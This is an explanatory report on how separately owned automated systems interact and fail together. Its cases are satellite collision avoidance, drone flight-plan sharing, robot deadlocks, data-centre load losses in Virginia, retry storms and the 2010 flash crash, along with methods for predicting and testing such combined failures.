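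Operators can also settle who gives way without an agreement if they use different risk thresholds. SpaceX's Starlink satellites move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the company gives 1 in 10,000 as the industry standard. When the probability is between those two levels, only the Starlink satellite moves if the other operator follows the standard. SpaceX told the FCC that, outside its deconfliction agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months to 31 May 2026.

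This informal division of roles works because one very large operator is much more cautious than most of the others. If the operator of a second large constellation adopted the same strict threshold, both might respond to the same warning. Safety would then depend more on an agreement about who moves.

### What the manoeuvre counts measure

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in those six months, or more than 1,100 a day. The total for the previous six months was 148,696, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. First-generation satellites made 65,137 of the 207,152 manoeuvres and averaged about 36 a year each. Second-generation satellites made 142,015 and averaged about 46.

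The 207,152 figure is not a count of near misses, because an encounter exactly at SpaceX's threshold would lead to a collision about once in 3.3 million cases if neither object manoeuvred. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) notes that raw counts also rise when a fleet grows or its operator chooses a stricter threshold. SpaceX reported 144,404 manoeuvres for the six months to May 2025, but de Selding noted in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that the company had lowered its threshold, which made it hard to tell whether orbits had become more dangerous.

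Not every manoeuvre involves another scheduler, because Starlink also avoids debris. The ten objects it avoided most often in the latest period were other operators' satellites, but they accounted for only 13,541 manoeuvres, or 6.5 per cent. The counts are good evidence of how much work collision avoidance takes, but not of how often two operators' decisions interfere.

### Manoeuvres that nobody announced

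SpaceX described two more direct cases in October 2026, detailed in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*. In one, on 1 October 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about nine kilometres from another company's satellite. Four and a half hours before the encounter, the other satellite manoeuvred, cutting the predicted distance to 57 metres. SpaceX detected the change within an hour, and its satellite moved, widening the gap to one kilometre.

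In August 2026, another Starlink satellite got an updated warning only 30 minutes before an encounter, too late to fire its engines. It turned its body and solar panels edge-on to make itself a smaller target, and the two satellites passed 134 metres apart. SpaceX blamed an unannounced manoeuvre by the other operator.

In both cases, one operator's decision upset another's plan. It is unclear whether software or a person ordered the other satellites to move, and both accounts come from SpaceX. The outcomes differed largely because of the delay before Starlink could respond, which left it hours to apply its fixed rule in the first case and too little time in the second.

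Thubron, in *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become*, reports that in December 2025 a Starlink satellite passed within 200 metres of one that the Chinese company CAS Space had launched three days earlier. SpaceX said that, as far as it knew, nobody had coordinated with operators already in orbit. CAS Space replied that it chooses launch times to avoid known objects and that the incident, if confirmed, happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites had separated from its rocket. This close approach is harder to classify because neither account establishes that one manoeuvre provoked another, but it was mainly a failure to share information.

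Such gaps are common. SpaceX says that in 2026 Starlink encountered about 650 manoeuvring satellites from other operators, who shared predicted positions for only about half of them. It also counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that came less than four hours after an unannounced manoeuvre. Not all were dangerous, but if a manoeuvre had created a risk, Starlink would have lacked the information to avoid the other satellite.

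UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after Starlink close approaches* reports that no global treaty or standard requires satellite operators to share such data. Some keep their plans private for commercial or strategic reasons, and Tesla Mag reports that others cannot get permission from their governments to share theirs. An Amazon executive said his company had no problem sharing the information. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) notes that operators often coordinate by email because no formal right-of-way rules exist.

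Private agreements between operators would be a slow substitute for a common rule. Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026) reports that the US government's new traffic coordination system had 70 major users in August 2026. If every pair needed its own agreement, they would have to negotiate 2,415 agreements. A common rule could replace these, provided operators also shared accurate positions and told one another when a satellite could not move.

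Satellites may not need constant contact to coordinate. Kim and colleagues simulated 52 encounters in which the satellites could share updates only after both had communicated with a ground station. A jointly planned strategy did almost as well as constant coordination, with 28.5 per cent fewer information exchanges. But the planner worked out both satellites' responses beforehand and gave them a common goal, so the result is better evidence for occasional contact between cooperating operators than for independent planning by rivals.

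Even a successful manoeuvre can bring a satellite close to others that were not involved in the original encounter. Mediasat relays a warning that automatic responses could set off a cascade of close approaches. In the October 2025 case, one satellite's manoeuvre forced another to move, which is one step of such a cascade. ESA proposes letting software make small, reversible corrections within preset limits, while requiring stricter conditions and coordination for major orbit changes. This would limit how much an automatic response could disturb other operators, but large changes would take longer.

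### Drones that file flight plans

Delivery drones can settle who gives way before they take off. In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration authorised the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly in the same area near Dallas without ground observers watching for other aircraft. The companies' software kept the drones apart by exchanging planned routes.

The industry standard for these exchanges, published by ASTM International, divides each flight into blocks of airspace with start and end times. Before a flight, an operator's software checks a shared directory for nearby plans, fetches their details from the other operators and looks for conflicts. The directory accepts the new plan only if the software has the current version of every relevant plan. This version check when a plan is recorded, which Amazon's DNS system lacked, prevents two operators from unknowingly booking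 the same block at once.

The separate operators' systems in Dallas therefore interact with each other, following fixed rules for exchanging plans. In August 2025, the FAA proposed national rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The rules would also cover the companies that provide these planning services.

If two flights have equal priority, the one filed first normally keeps its place. This gives each operator a clear role but can put most of the delay on companies that cannot plan ahead. Suppose a narrow route admits one drone a minute. A parcel company files its flights the night before and takes the first eight minutes of every ten. A restaurant files when an order arrives, which is equally likely to be at the start of any minute. If it has only an occasional order, its average wait is

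(8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 10 = 3.6 minutes.

The parcel company never waits because it files first. Giving the restaurant priority would not reduce the total delay, because the displaced parcel flight would wait just as long for a free minute. But if the parcel company left every fifth minute free instead of two minutes in a row, the restaurant's average wait would fall to 2 minutes.

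Giving priority to whoever files first can also encourage operators to book more places than they need, much as shops over-order when they expect a shortage. A fee for unused bookings or a limit on how early operators can file would discourage this, but either could make planning harder for an operator with a legitimate reason to book in advance.

Shared flight plans also cannot prevent collisions with obstacles that are not in any filed plan. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The crashes involved only Amazon's fleet, not an interaction between two operators' systems.

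### How a deadlock forms

Vehicles that always stop before a collision can still block one another. A *deadlock* is a situation in which each party waits for something that only another waiting party can release. In 1971, Edward Coffman and two other computer scientists set out four conditions, all of which have to hold:

- *Mutual exclusion:* only one party can use each resource at a time.
- *Hold and wait:* a party keeps one resource while it waits for another.
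- *No pre-emption:* nobody can take a resource away before its user releases it.
- *Circular wait:* the parties form a loop in which each waits for a resource that the next one holds.

Suppose a hospital has two robot fleets from different suppliers. Meal robots come down in a lift and leave through a narrow corridor. Laundry robots take the same corridor to the lift and go up. Both return by other routes. The lift and the corridor each have room for one robot, and neither fleet's robots will reverse.

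Neither fleet deadlocks when it operates alone. Every meal robot takes the lift first and then the corridor, while every laundry robot takes the corridor first and then the lift. A robot may have to wait for another in its own fleet, but the robot ahead can always leave. When both fleets operate together, a meal robot can hold the lift while it waits for the corridor, and a laundry robot can hold the corridor while it waits for the lift, so neither can move.

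If each fleet makes two trips an hour at random times, and each robot holds its first resource for 30 seconds before it needs the second, robots from the two fleets would deadlock about once every 15 hours. This would never happen in either supplier's own tests.

Breaking any one of the four conditions prevents deadlock. A wider corridor would remove mutual exclusion there. A shared booking system could make each robot reserve the lift and the corridor together before entering either, which would end hold and wait but leave the lift or the corridor idle for part of each trip. If both fleets had to reserve the corridor before the lift, no loop could form.

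Letting robots reverse would supply the missing pre-emption. One supplier could add this without the other's agreement, but its robots would then lose time in every standoff. If both suppliers add it, two robots may keep backing away, returning together and meeting again, a *livelock* in which they move without making progress. Random waiting times would usually separate them, though a fixed order of priority would do so faster.

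### Evidence from hospitals, warehouses and streets

Developers have built several ways for robots from different suppliers to work together. Open-RMF, open-source software first developed for hospitals in Singapore, keeps a shared schedule of where each fleet expects its robots to go. When two routes conflict, the fleets propose alternatives and a separate program chooses a combination. Open-RMF can also control access to lifts and doors. VDA 5050, an interface from the German car industry, instead lets one control system send orders to vehicles from different manufacturers.

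Using one controller makes one party responsible for deciding which robot goes first, even when several companies made the robots. Negotiation leaves each fleet more control but depends on every fleet reporting its plans accurately. Both designs are evidence that developers take the problem seriously, but neither shows how often mixed fleets get stuck in daily use. Many deadlocks probably leave little record, because staff can usually free two robots by moving one.

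In July 2021, three robots collided at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, causing a fire. All three belonged to a single operator's system, so the accident is evidence of the danger from dense robot traffic, but not of the danger from incompatible fleets.

The best-known robotaxi blockages also happened within single fleets. In June 2022, several driverless Cruise cars stopped at the same junction in San Francisco and blocked traffic for hours, until staff came to move them. In August 2024, Waymo's cars repeatedly honked at one another while manoeuvring in a San Francisco car park at night, because Waymo had programmed them to honk when another vehicle reversed too close. The honking arose from interaction between the cars, but Waymo owned them all and could change the rule for the whole fleet.

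On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. Although one company ran all these cars, the power cut led many of them to compete for the same staff. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

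## Shutdowns and overloads that spread between systems

The Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped because of a common cause, the power cut. In a *cascade*, by contrast, one system's reaction triggers the next system's. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the later systems would have reacted if the earlier ones had not. Strengthening the first system can stop a cascade, but it does not protect the others from an outside event that affects them all.

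Data centres in northern Virginia provide examples of both shutdowns and overloads that spread between systems. When the grid's voltage looks unsafe, they switch to batteries and generators. The equipment that controls the switch follows fixed settings and does not learn. Many companies own the data centres, Dominion Energy owns the power lines, and PJM runs the wider grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia.

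### Six dips in 82 seconds

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on one of the area's 230-kilovolt lines. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, which is normal practice because most faults on overhead lines are brief. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

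The equipment at each end of the line made three attempts. The first two coincided and the rest were staggered. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the body that sets North American grid standards, lists the times of the dips. The last column below counts the dips in the minute up to and including each one:

| Dip | Seconds after first dip | Cause | Length, milliseconds | Dips in the past minute |
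|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Original fault | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reconnect | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | End A reconnects | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | End B reconnects | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | End A reconnects | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | End B reconnects | 59 | 2 |

Some data centres had controls that counted voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute made a site switch to backup power and stay on it until staff reconnected the site to the grid by hand. In this disturbance, the third dip came after 16 seconds. About 1,500 MW of load disconnected during the disturbance, and NERC found that roughly 1,260 MW of it did so at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

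Retrying a line and leaving a supply that keeps failing are both sensible rules, but the long loss of load needed both. Without the retries there would have been one dip, and without the counters most of the load would probably have returned within seconds. The counters would not have acted if the rounds of attempts had started 61 seconds apart, because no minute would have contained more than two dips. A threshold of five dips a minute would also have kept them from acting, but a threshold of four would not.

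This was therefore an interaction hazard between Dominion's line equipment and its customers' controls, but a common-cause failure among the data centres themselves. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 separate points of demand at 25 to 30 substations, which lost between 2 and 85 MW each. All of them were exposed to the same dips, and each would have disconnected even if the others had stayed connected.

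### A second wave

On 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line in the same area. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's measurements and a preliminary timeline from Dominion. About 2,970 MW of data-centre demand left the grid in a first wave, followed by 1,099 MW in a second wave 67 seconds later.

When a large load disconnects, less power flows through the lines and the voltage rises. PJM says this high voltage caused the second wave of sites to disconnect. If so, those sites were part of a cascade, because they would have stayed connected if the first group had.

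New voltage dips could have disconnected some of the sites that PJM says left because of high voltage. The line's later reconnection attempts came about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault, almost exactly the same timing as in 2024, and Dominion records the second wave ten seconds after the last attempt. The first wave came a few seconds after the third and fourth dips, which would fit controls that disconnect a site after three dips. Logs from the individual sites could settle this by showing whether each one disconnected because the voltage was too high or too low.

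The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM gives a total of about 3,800 MW. Its figure is the fall in demand across its whole grid, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or 3,779 MW. Demand in Dominion's area fell by 3,869 MW. Both are net changes between two moments, so they would be smaller than the sum of the waves if a site had already returned to the grid or other customers had increased their use.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the recorded times also conflict. PJM records its lowest demand at 7:56:45, 55 seconds before Dominion's second wave, when only 2,970 MW should have disconnected. The two companies may have used different clocks or measuring intervals, or Dominion may have attributed too little of the lost load to the first wave. The figure for total load lost is more reliable than its division into waves.

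### What the grid lost

Neither event caused a blackout. In 2024, the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7 per cent above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting nine capacitor banks, devices that support voltage when demand is high. In 2026, the frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes (the rules allow 30), and the data centres reconnected within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

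The concern is that the losses are growing. A similar event on 17 February 2025 removed about 1,500 MW of demand by PJM's count, or 1,800 MW according to Utility Dive's account of NERC's annual report. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power station, but much less for the sudden loss of big customers. Demand that comes back all at once could also cause trouble, although it did not in 2024. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that both bodies proposed new rules that November, after a federal order.

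### Whether similar designs leave together

Suppose 60 sites draw 25 MW each, and each disconnects from the grid in one fault out of 20. If they disconnect independently, a fault removes 75 MW of demand on average, and a loss of even 250 MW is very rare. If they all have the same threshold for disconnecting, they disconnect together, so one fault in 20 removes 1,500 MW and the others remove nothing.

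POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* argues that the second case is close to reality. Its author, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at AWS, says the industry copied standard designs from campus to campus, so thousands of nearly identical devices now monitor the same voltage without coordination. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

Equipment settings make it plausible that a shutdown could spread between systems. In NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), the manufacturer Schneider Electric says that several of its backup power supplies have traditionally switched fully to batteries when the voltage falls below half of normal. They then wait for one second of stable supply and return to it over about ten seconds. Voltage dips as deep as those of 2024 would have switched every such unit to its batteries at the same time.

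With new firmware, the units tolerate a voltage drop to between 15 and 50 per cent of normal for up to 1.5 seconds, and draw 90 per cent of their power from the grid again within 0.3 seconds of recovery. The longest dip in 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds. The units would still act at the same time after the update, but their shared response would be much less disruptive. A separate control that counts dips could still disconnect the whole site from the grid.

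Dominion's measurements support part of Savalia's argument. At the same conference, Dominion described repeated load losses of 500 to 1,700 MW since July 2024, each affecting 18 to 40 substations. Some data centres stayed connected through a fault regardless of their distance from it, and sites belonging to one company could respond differently because their designs differed. Design therefore seems to matter more than distance. But this also means that the sites are not all alike, and the finding does not establish how much of the lost load shared any one design.

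The pattern also appears outside Virginia and in other kinds of computing. CIGRE USNC (2025), the US committee of an international association of grid engineers, lists load losses among cryptocurrency miners in Texas and three events at Irish data centres, the largest of 321 MW. It also notes that similar voltage dips in Texas produced very different reductions in demand, which is evidence against a single shared threshold there.

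### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The Virginia line stopped retrying after three attempts at each end. Computers that retry failed requests can do more damage, because their retries take up the capacity the service needs to recover. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls the result a *metastable failure*. A trigger, such as a brief fault or surge in demand, pushes a system into overload, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone.

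Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second, in the order they arrive, and its users send 700 new ones. A user's program gives up on a request after one second and sends it again, up to twice. The server cannot tell that anyone has given up, so it still processes the old copies. Now the server stops for two seconds:

| Second | Server | New requests | Retries | Processed | Waiting at the end |
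|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stopped | 700 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| 2 | Stopped | 700 | 700 | 0 | 2,100 |
| 3 | Working | 700 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 4 | Working | 700 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 4,300 |
| 5 | Working | 700 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 5,400 |

From the third second on, the server is running at full capacity again, but none of its work is useful because every request it reaches has waited more than a second and the sender has stopped waiting for a reply. Each new request is therefore sent three times, so 2,100 arrive every second at a server that can process 1,000. If the server had stopped for only one second, no request would have waited long enough to time out, and the queue would have cleared 2.3 seconds later.

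Bronson and colleagues call a system *vulnerable* if it works normally but a large enough trigger could leave it stuck. The server in this example is vulnerable when it receives between 333 and 1,000 new requests a second. Below 333, it can keep up even if users send every request three times. After a long enough pause, a server that had been running at 70 per cent of capacity would recover only if demand fell by more than half, even though an operator might reasonably have thought it had room to spare.

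The danger can also depend on how many operators share the service. If seven firms each make 100 new requests a second, any three together send at most 900 a second, including retries, and the service recovers from the two-second stop. Any four can send 1,200 a second and keep it overloaded. Tests with one, two or three firms would all pass, as they did for the hauliers whose corrections grew into swings.

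Waiting longer before each retry postpones the extra load without removing it, because every new request still becomes three. Random waits prevent retries from arriving in bursts but leave the total unchanged. Capping retries at 10 per cent of new requests would work better, because at most 770 requests would arrive each second and the service would clear its queue within about six seconds of restarting. The server could also discard requests that had waited more than a second, leaving its capacity for those that were still useful. The cap depends on the users' programs, but the service's owner can discard old requests without anyone else's help.

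A cache can create the same kind of loop as retries. Suppose a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 4,500 of every 5,000 requests and leaves 500 for a database that can process 1,000. If the cache restarts empty, all 5,000 go to the database. The database cannot answer most of them in time, so the cache refills slowly or not at all.

### How common these failures are

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identifies 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports. It attributes at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over the previous decade to such failures. Retries helped to sustain more than half of the failures studied. Engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration, accounted for about 45 per cent of the triggers. Operators often had to reject or limit incoming work before the system could recover.

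The survey is good evidence that the problem recurs at well-run companies. It cannot show how often the problem occurs, because companies choose which outages to report and how much to explain. The interacting programs in such reports also usually belong to the same company.

In two later outages, a fault also started the trouble and programs doing their normal work prolonged it. On 12 June 2025, faulty policy data crashed a Google Cloud program that checks whether requests are allowed. According to Google's incident report, the restarting copies in its larger regions overloaded a database they all used, because they lacked the randomised delays that would have spread them out. Engineers had to slow the restarts in the Iowa region, which took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. The collapse of AWS's lease renewals that October also lasted long after its cause had gone.

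### The flash crash of 2010

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is better evidence about systems with separate owners. It involved trading programs from many rival firms, and none had access to the others' rules. The firms did not publish those rules, so it is unclear how many used learned models. The main program in the official account followed a simple fixed rule.

Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published that account as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some and soon began reselling them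 to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

Volume was a poor guide to how many buyers there were, because each resale added to it. Suppose other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute. If nobody resells what the program sells, its sales settle at 989 a minute:

S = 0.09 × (10,000 + S).

If each contract is resold five times, S inside the brackets becomes 6S, and sales settle at 1,957 a minute. With 11 resales, it becomes 12S. Each contract the program sells then raises its target by 1.08 contracts, so its sales grow every minute until it runs out of contracts to sell. The real program sold its 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

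The futures price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms' programs there automatically stopped trading because prices had moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some orders were then filled at prices that nobody had expected to be used, and shares in large companies sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

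This part of the crash was a cascade because each firm's withdrawal made prices more extreme and gave the next firm a reason to withdraw. It resembles the second wave in Virginia, where data centres that disconnected to protect themselves may have raised the voltage for those still connected.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected to the official account the day after it appeared. It said the fund manager's orders made up less than 9 per cent of the volume while they were being filled, and that more than half were filled as prices recovered. The regulators' figures support the second point, because the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The program is therefore less likely to have caused the crash alone, but it could still have started the fall.

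*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual accounts and found that the most active high-frequency traders traded during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. Their programs did not malfunction or change strategy. Behaviour that had been harmless under normal selling pressure became harmful under the abnormal pressure of the crash.

Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, placed the orders that Chiodo and Müller partly blame. US prosecutors charged him in 2015, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them). His program stopped at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the data fitted the regulators' explanation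 that it was caused by a large, badly executed sale in a nervous market.

These accounts differ over whether the trigger was clumsy trading, dishonest trading or just the last of many pushes that afternoon, but all of them rely on other firms' programs to explain why selling pressure made prices fall so fast. The case for interaction therefore does not depend on which trigger is correct.

### Trading halts

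At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the futures exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. This one case is weak evidence that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway. But the pause could plausibly have helped, because a pause stops programs from reacting to one another's latest trades and gives other buyers time to place orders.

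The exchange's pause applied to every trader in the E-mini, whereas in the stock market each firm paused on its own. When one firm stops alone, the others keep trading with fewer buyers. After the crash, regulators introduced halts for individual shares that apply on all US exchanges.

Those halts themselves caused problems on 24 August 2015, when sharp price falls set off 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so when some of those shares were halted, traders could not tell what the fund was worth, and many were reluctant to bid for it. Some funds then traded well below the value of their holdings, which set off more halts.

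Traders may also rush to sell if they expect a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading pause after a 5 per cent fall in its main share index and a full closure after a 7 per cent fall. The index passed both limits on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. Bad economic news was also driving prices down, so the rule's effect is uncertain. Many of the sellers were individuals rather than programs.

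A halt also works only because orders can wait. A power grid cannot stop for five seconds while its operators find out which data centres are disconnecting, because supply must always match demand.

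## How far combined outcomes can be predicted and tested

Anyone who knew both Dominion's retry times and the settings of its customers' dip counters could have predicted the loss of load in July 2024, but nobody had combined this information.

People also call a combined outcome unpredictable when small differences grow, when the computation is too hard, or when the systems keep changing. These problems need different remedies.

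### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

Information can be missing even inside one company. USENIX's *Managing Systems in an Age of Dynamic Complexity* (2019) points out that administrators now usually run several programs that control other programs, and have to work out how these controllers might interact. The remedy is to share rules and settings, but these may not be written down. *Cross-System Interaction Failures* (Xu and Sun, 2024) notes that few formal descriptions exist of how systems should interact.

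When small differences grow over time, as in chaotic traffic, better measurement extends a forecast only a little. If errors double every round, counting vehicles ten times as accurately adds about three rounds to a useful forecast. An operator can keep measuring and forecast only a short way ahead, or make the schedulers react less strongly so that errors shrink.

Predicting the combined outcome can take too much computation even if everyone knows every scheduler's rules. Ten schedulers with ten settings each have 10¹⁰ combinations, and a computer that simulates 1,000 a second would need about 116 days to try them all. With 20 schedulers, it would need more than three billion years. The search is unnecessary if a limit holds for every combination. For example, if 20 chargers can each draw at most 7 kW, they cannot draw more than 140 kW together, whatever their software does.

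A correct prediction can go out of date. If ten operators each update their software once a month, the combination changes about every three days. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) found that only 6 per cent of the integration tests for Spark, a widely used data-processing program, tested it with the other systems it depends on. Those tests always used one particular version of each system, which might not be the version a customer runs. Operators can repeat joint tests after each update, but a scheduler that keeps learning changes without one, so they also need to monitor it in use.

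### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. His argument has four premises:

1. In any large system, parts and people sometimes fail, and no amount of care prevents this entirely.
2. If the parts interact in complex ways, small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand.
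3. If the parts are also tightly coupled, with little slack or time between steps, trouble spreads before anyone can intervene.
4. Complex interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and strict procedures. No organisation can fully provide both.

Perrow concluded that accidents are "normal" in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, meaning that they follow from the design, not that they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices can add to the complexity, as AWS's extra Enactors did.

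Perrow's conclusion is weaker than it sounds because his premises do not give a rate. An accident that happens once in a million years is also unavoidable in his sense. His theory is also difficult to test, because complexity is hard to measure without looking at which systems have had accidents. Interaction hazards strengthen his case, though, because they do not depend on his first premise. The booksellers' prices rose out of control even though neither program failed.

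In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Their work, known as the high-reliability school, challenges Perrow's fourth premise because these organisations switched between strict hierarchy and local judgement. On a carrier, orders normally come from above, but a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. The crews also trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes.

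In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views by examining how the US controlled its nuclear weapons. He described many near-accidents in an organisation that had much of the discipline and redundancy the Berkeley group admired, and concluded that Perrow's view fitted better. The high-reliability view has a further weakness when applied to schedulers with separate owners, because rival hauliers lack an aircraft carrier's single commander and common aim, and a firm that reports its own near miss may be helping a competitor.

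Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to the emphasis on failure, because making each part more reliable does not remove hazards that come from how the parts interact. She treats safety as a control problem, in which somebody must identify the dangerous states of the whole system and enforce limits that keep it out of them. On this view, complexity makes accidents harder to prevent but not inevitable.

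### Two schedulers as a control problem

Google engineers explain Leveson's method of hazard analysis in an article for the computing association USENIX. We can illustrate the method's steps with two companies, A and B, whose software charges cars through the same 200 kW transformer.

The analyst starts with a loss to prevent, which here is a power cut. The analyst then identifies a *hazard*, a state of the whole system that could lead to the loss under bad conditions. Here the hazard is a combined load above 200 kW. Next, the analyst draws a diagram showing who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Each company can raise or lower the power of its own chargers and see the transformer's total load. The grid company can also see the total, but can act only by cutting power to the street.

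The method allows for four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to company A, and company B needs the same analysis:

| Type | Example for company A |
|---|---|
| A needed action is missing | A does not reduce its load when the total passes 200 kW |
| The action is wrong or inadequate | A raises its load by more than the spare capacity |
| The timing or order is wrong | A raises its load before B has finished lowering its own |
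| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | A ends a reduction while B's load is still high |

The last step is to find out what could cause each unsafe action. A's software could be faulty, its readings could be wrong or missing, its commands could get lost, or the chargers could ignore them. Suppose the total load is 160 kW. Both companies correctly read that 40 kW is spare, and each adds 40 kW, which brings the total to 240 kW. The readings are accurate, but they don't show either company what the other is about to do. This leads to the safety requirement that no company may raise its load until it has reserved the capacity.

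Leveson also uses four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of what it controls and a way to observe it. Neither charging company has a model of its rival's plans or a way to act on its rival's chargers. The grid company has the right goal and can observe the total, but its only action causes the loss it is trying to prevent. So nobody properly controls the combined load. The method is good at exposing this problem, but it cannot make anyone fix it.

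Google's own example involves several programs with one owner. An automatic program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its quota. In 2021, incorrect data showed a critical service using far less than it really was, and the program calculated a much smaller quota. Google delayed the reduction for several weeks so that staff could object, but they received no alert about it. When the reduction took effect, it caused a major outage. The system had been in a hazardous state for weeks, so engineers had much more time to act before the outage than during it.

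Tang and colleagues describe a similar Google outage, perhaps the same one. A monitor that was no longer registered gave a reading of zero, which the quota system used as the expected load.

According to the USENIX article, analysing one of Google's complex systems takes weeks of engineering work, and the analyses have uncovered hundreds of dangerous scenarios before they led to an outage. This is useful evidence from a very experienced company, but the article does not compare the method with any other, and it explains the 2021 outage in hindsight. The method also identifies possible scenarios without estimating their probabilities, so an operator still has to decide which ones to fix.

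### Why testing every pair is not enough

Ten systems form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four, and 1,013 groups of two or more in total. Testing only the pairs would miss the problem with the four hauliers, whose swings grew when all four ran together but settled when any three did.

Testing all ten together would not cover the smaller groups either. In a line of cars, one car that strongly damps traffic waves can hide the effect of three that enlarge them. The full line passes the test, but the other three fail when that car leaves the line.

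*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shortcut for finding failures that sustain themselves, such as retry storms. The analyst still examines systems in pairs, checking whether one system's attempt to recover can push the other out of its normal state. If it can, the analyst draws an arrow from the first to the second. If A can push B, B can push C, and C can push A, the arrows form a loop that testing any two of the systems together would not show. For ten systems, this method takes 90 checks, one in each direction for every pair, and then a search for loops.

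Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that if there is no cycle, the systems cannot keep destabilising one another after the original disturbance has passed. The proof relies on three main assumptions: each system can recover when its surroundings behave well, all the systems can be stable at the same time, and simultaneous actions have the same effect as actions taken one after another. Hauliers who together overfill a dock violate the second assumption, so someone still has to add up their loads. Race conditions can violate the third assumption.

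A cycle does not always lead to a failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that a server can prevent a retry storm by serving new requests before retries, even though the cycle remains.

The method depends on a good model of each system, which separate owners may not want to provide. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) uses running software instead. It injects faults and links the observed effects into chains to find chains that could sustain themselves.

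### How often interaction failures occur

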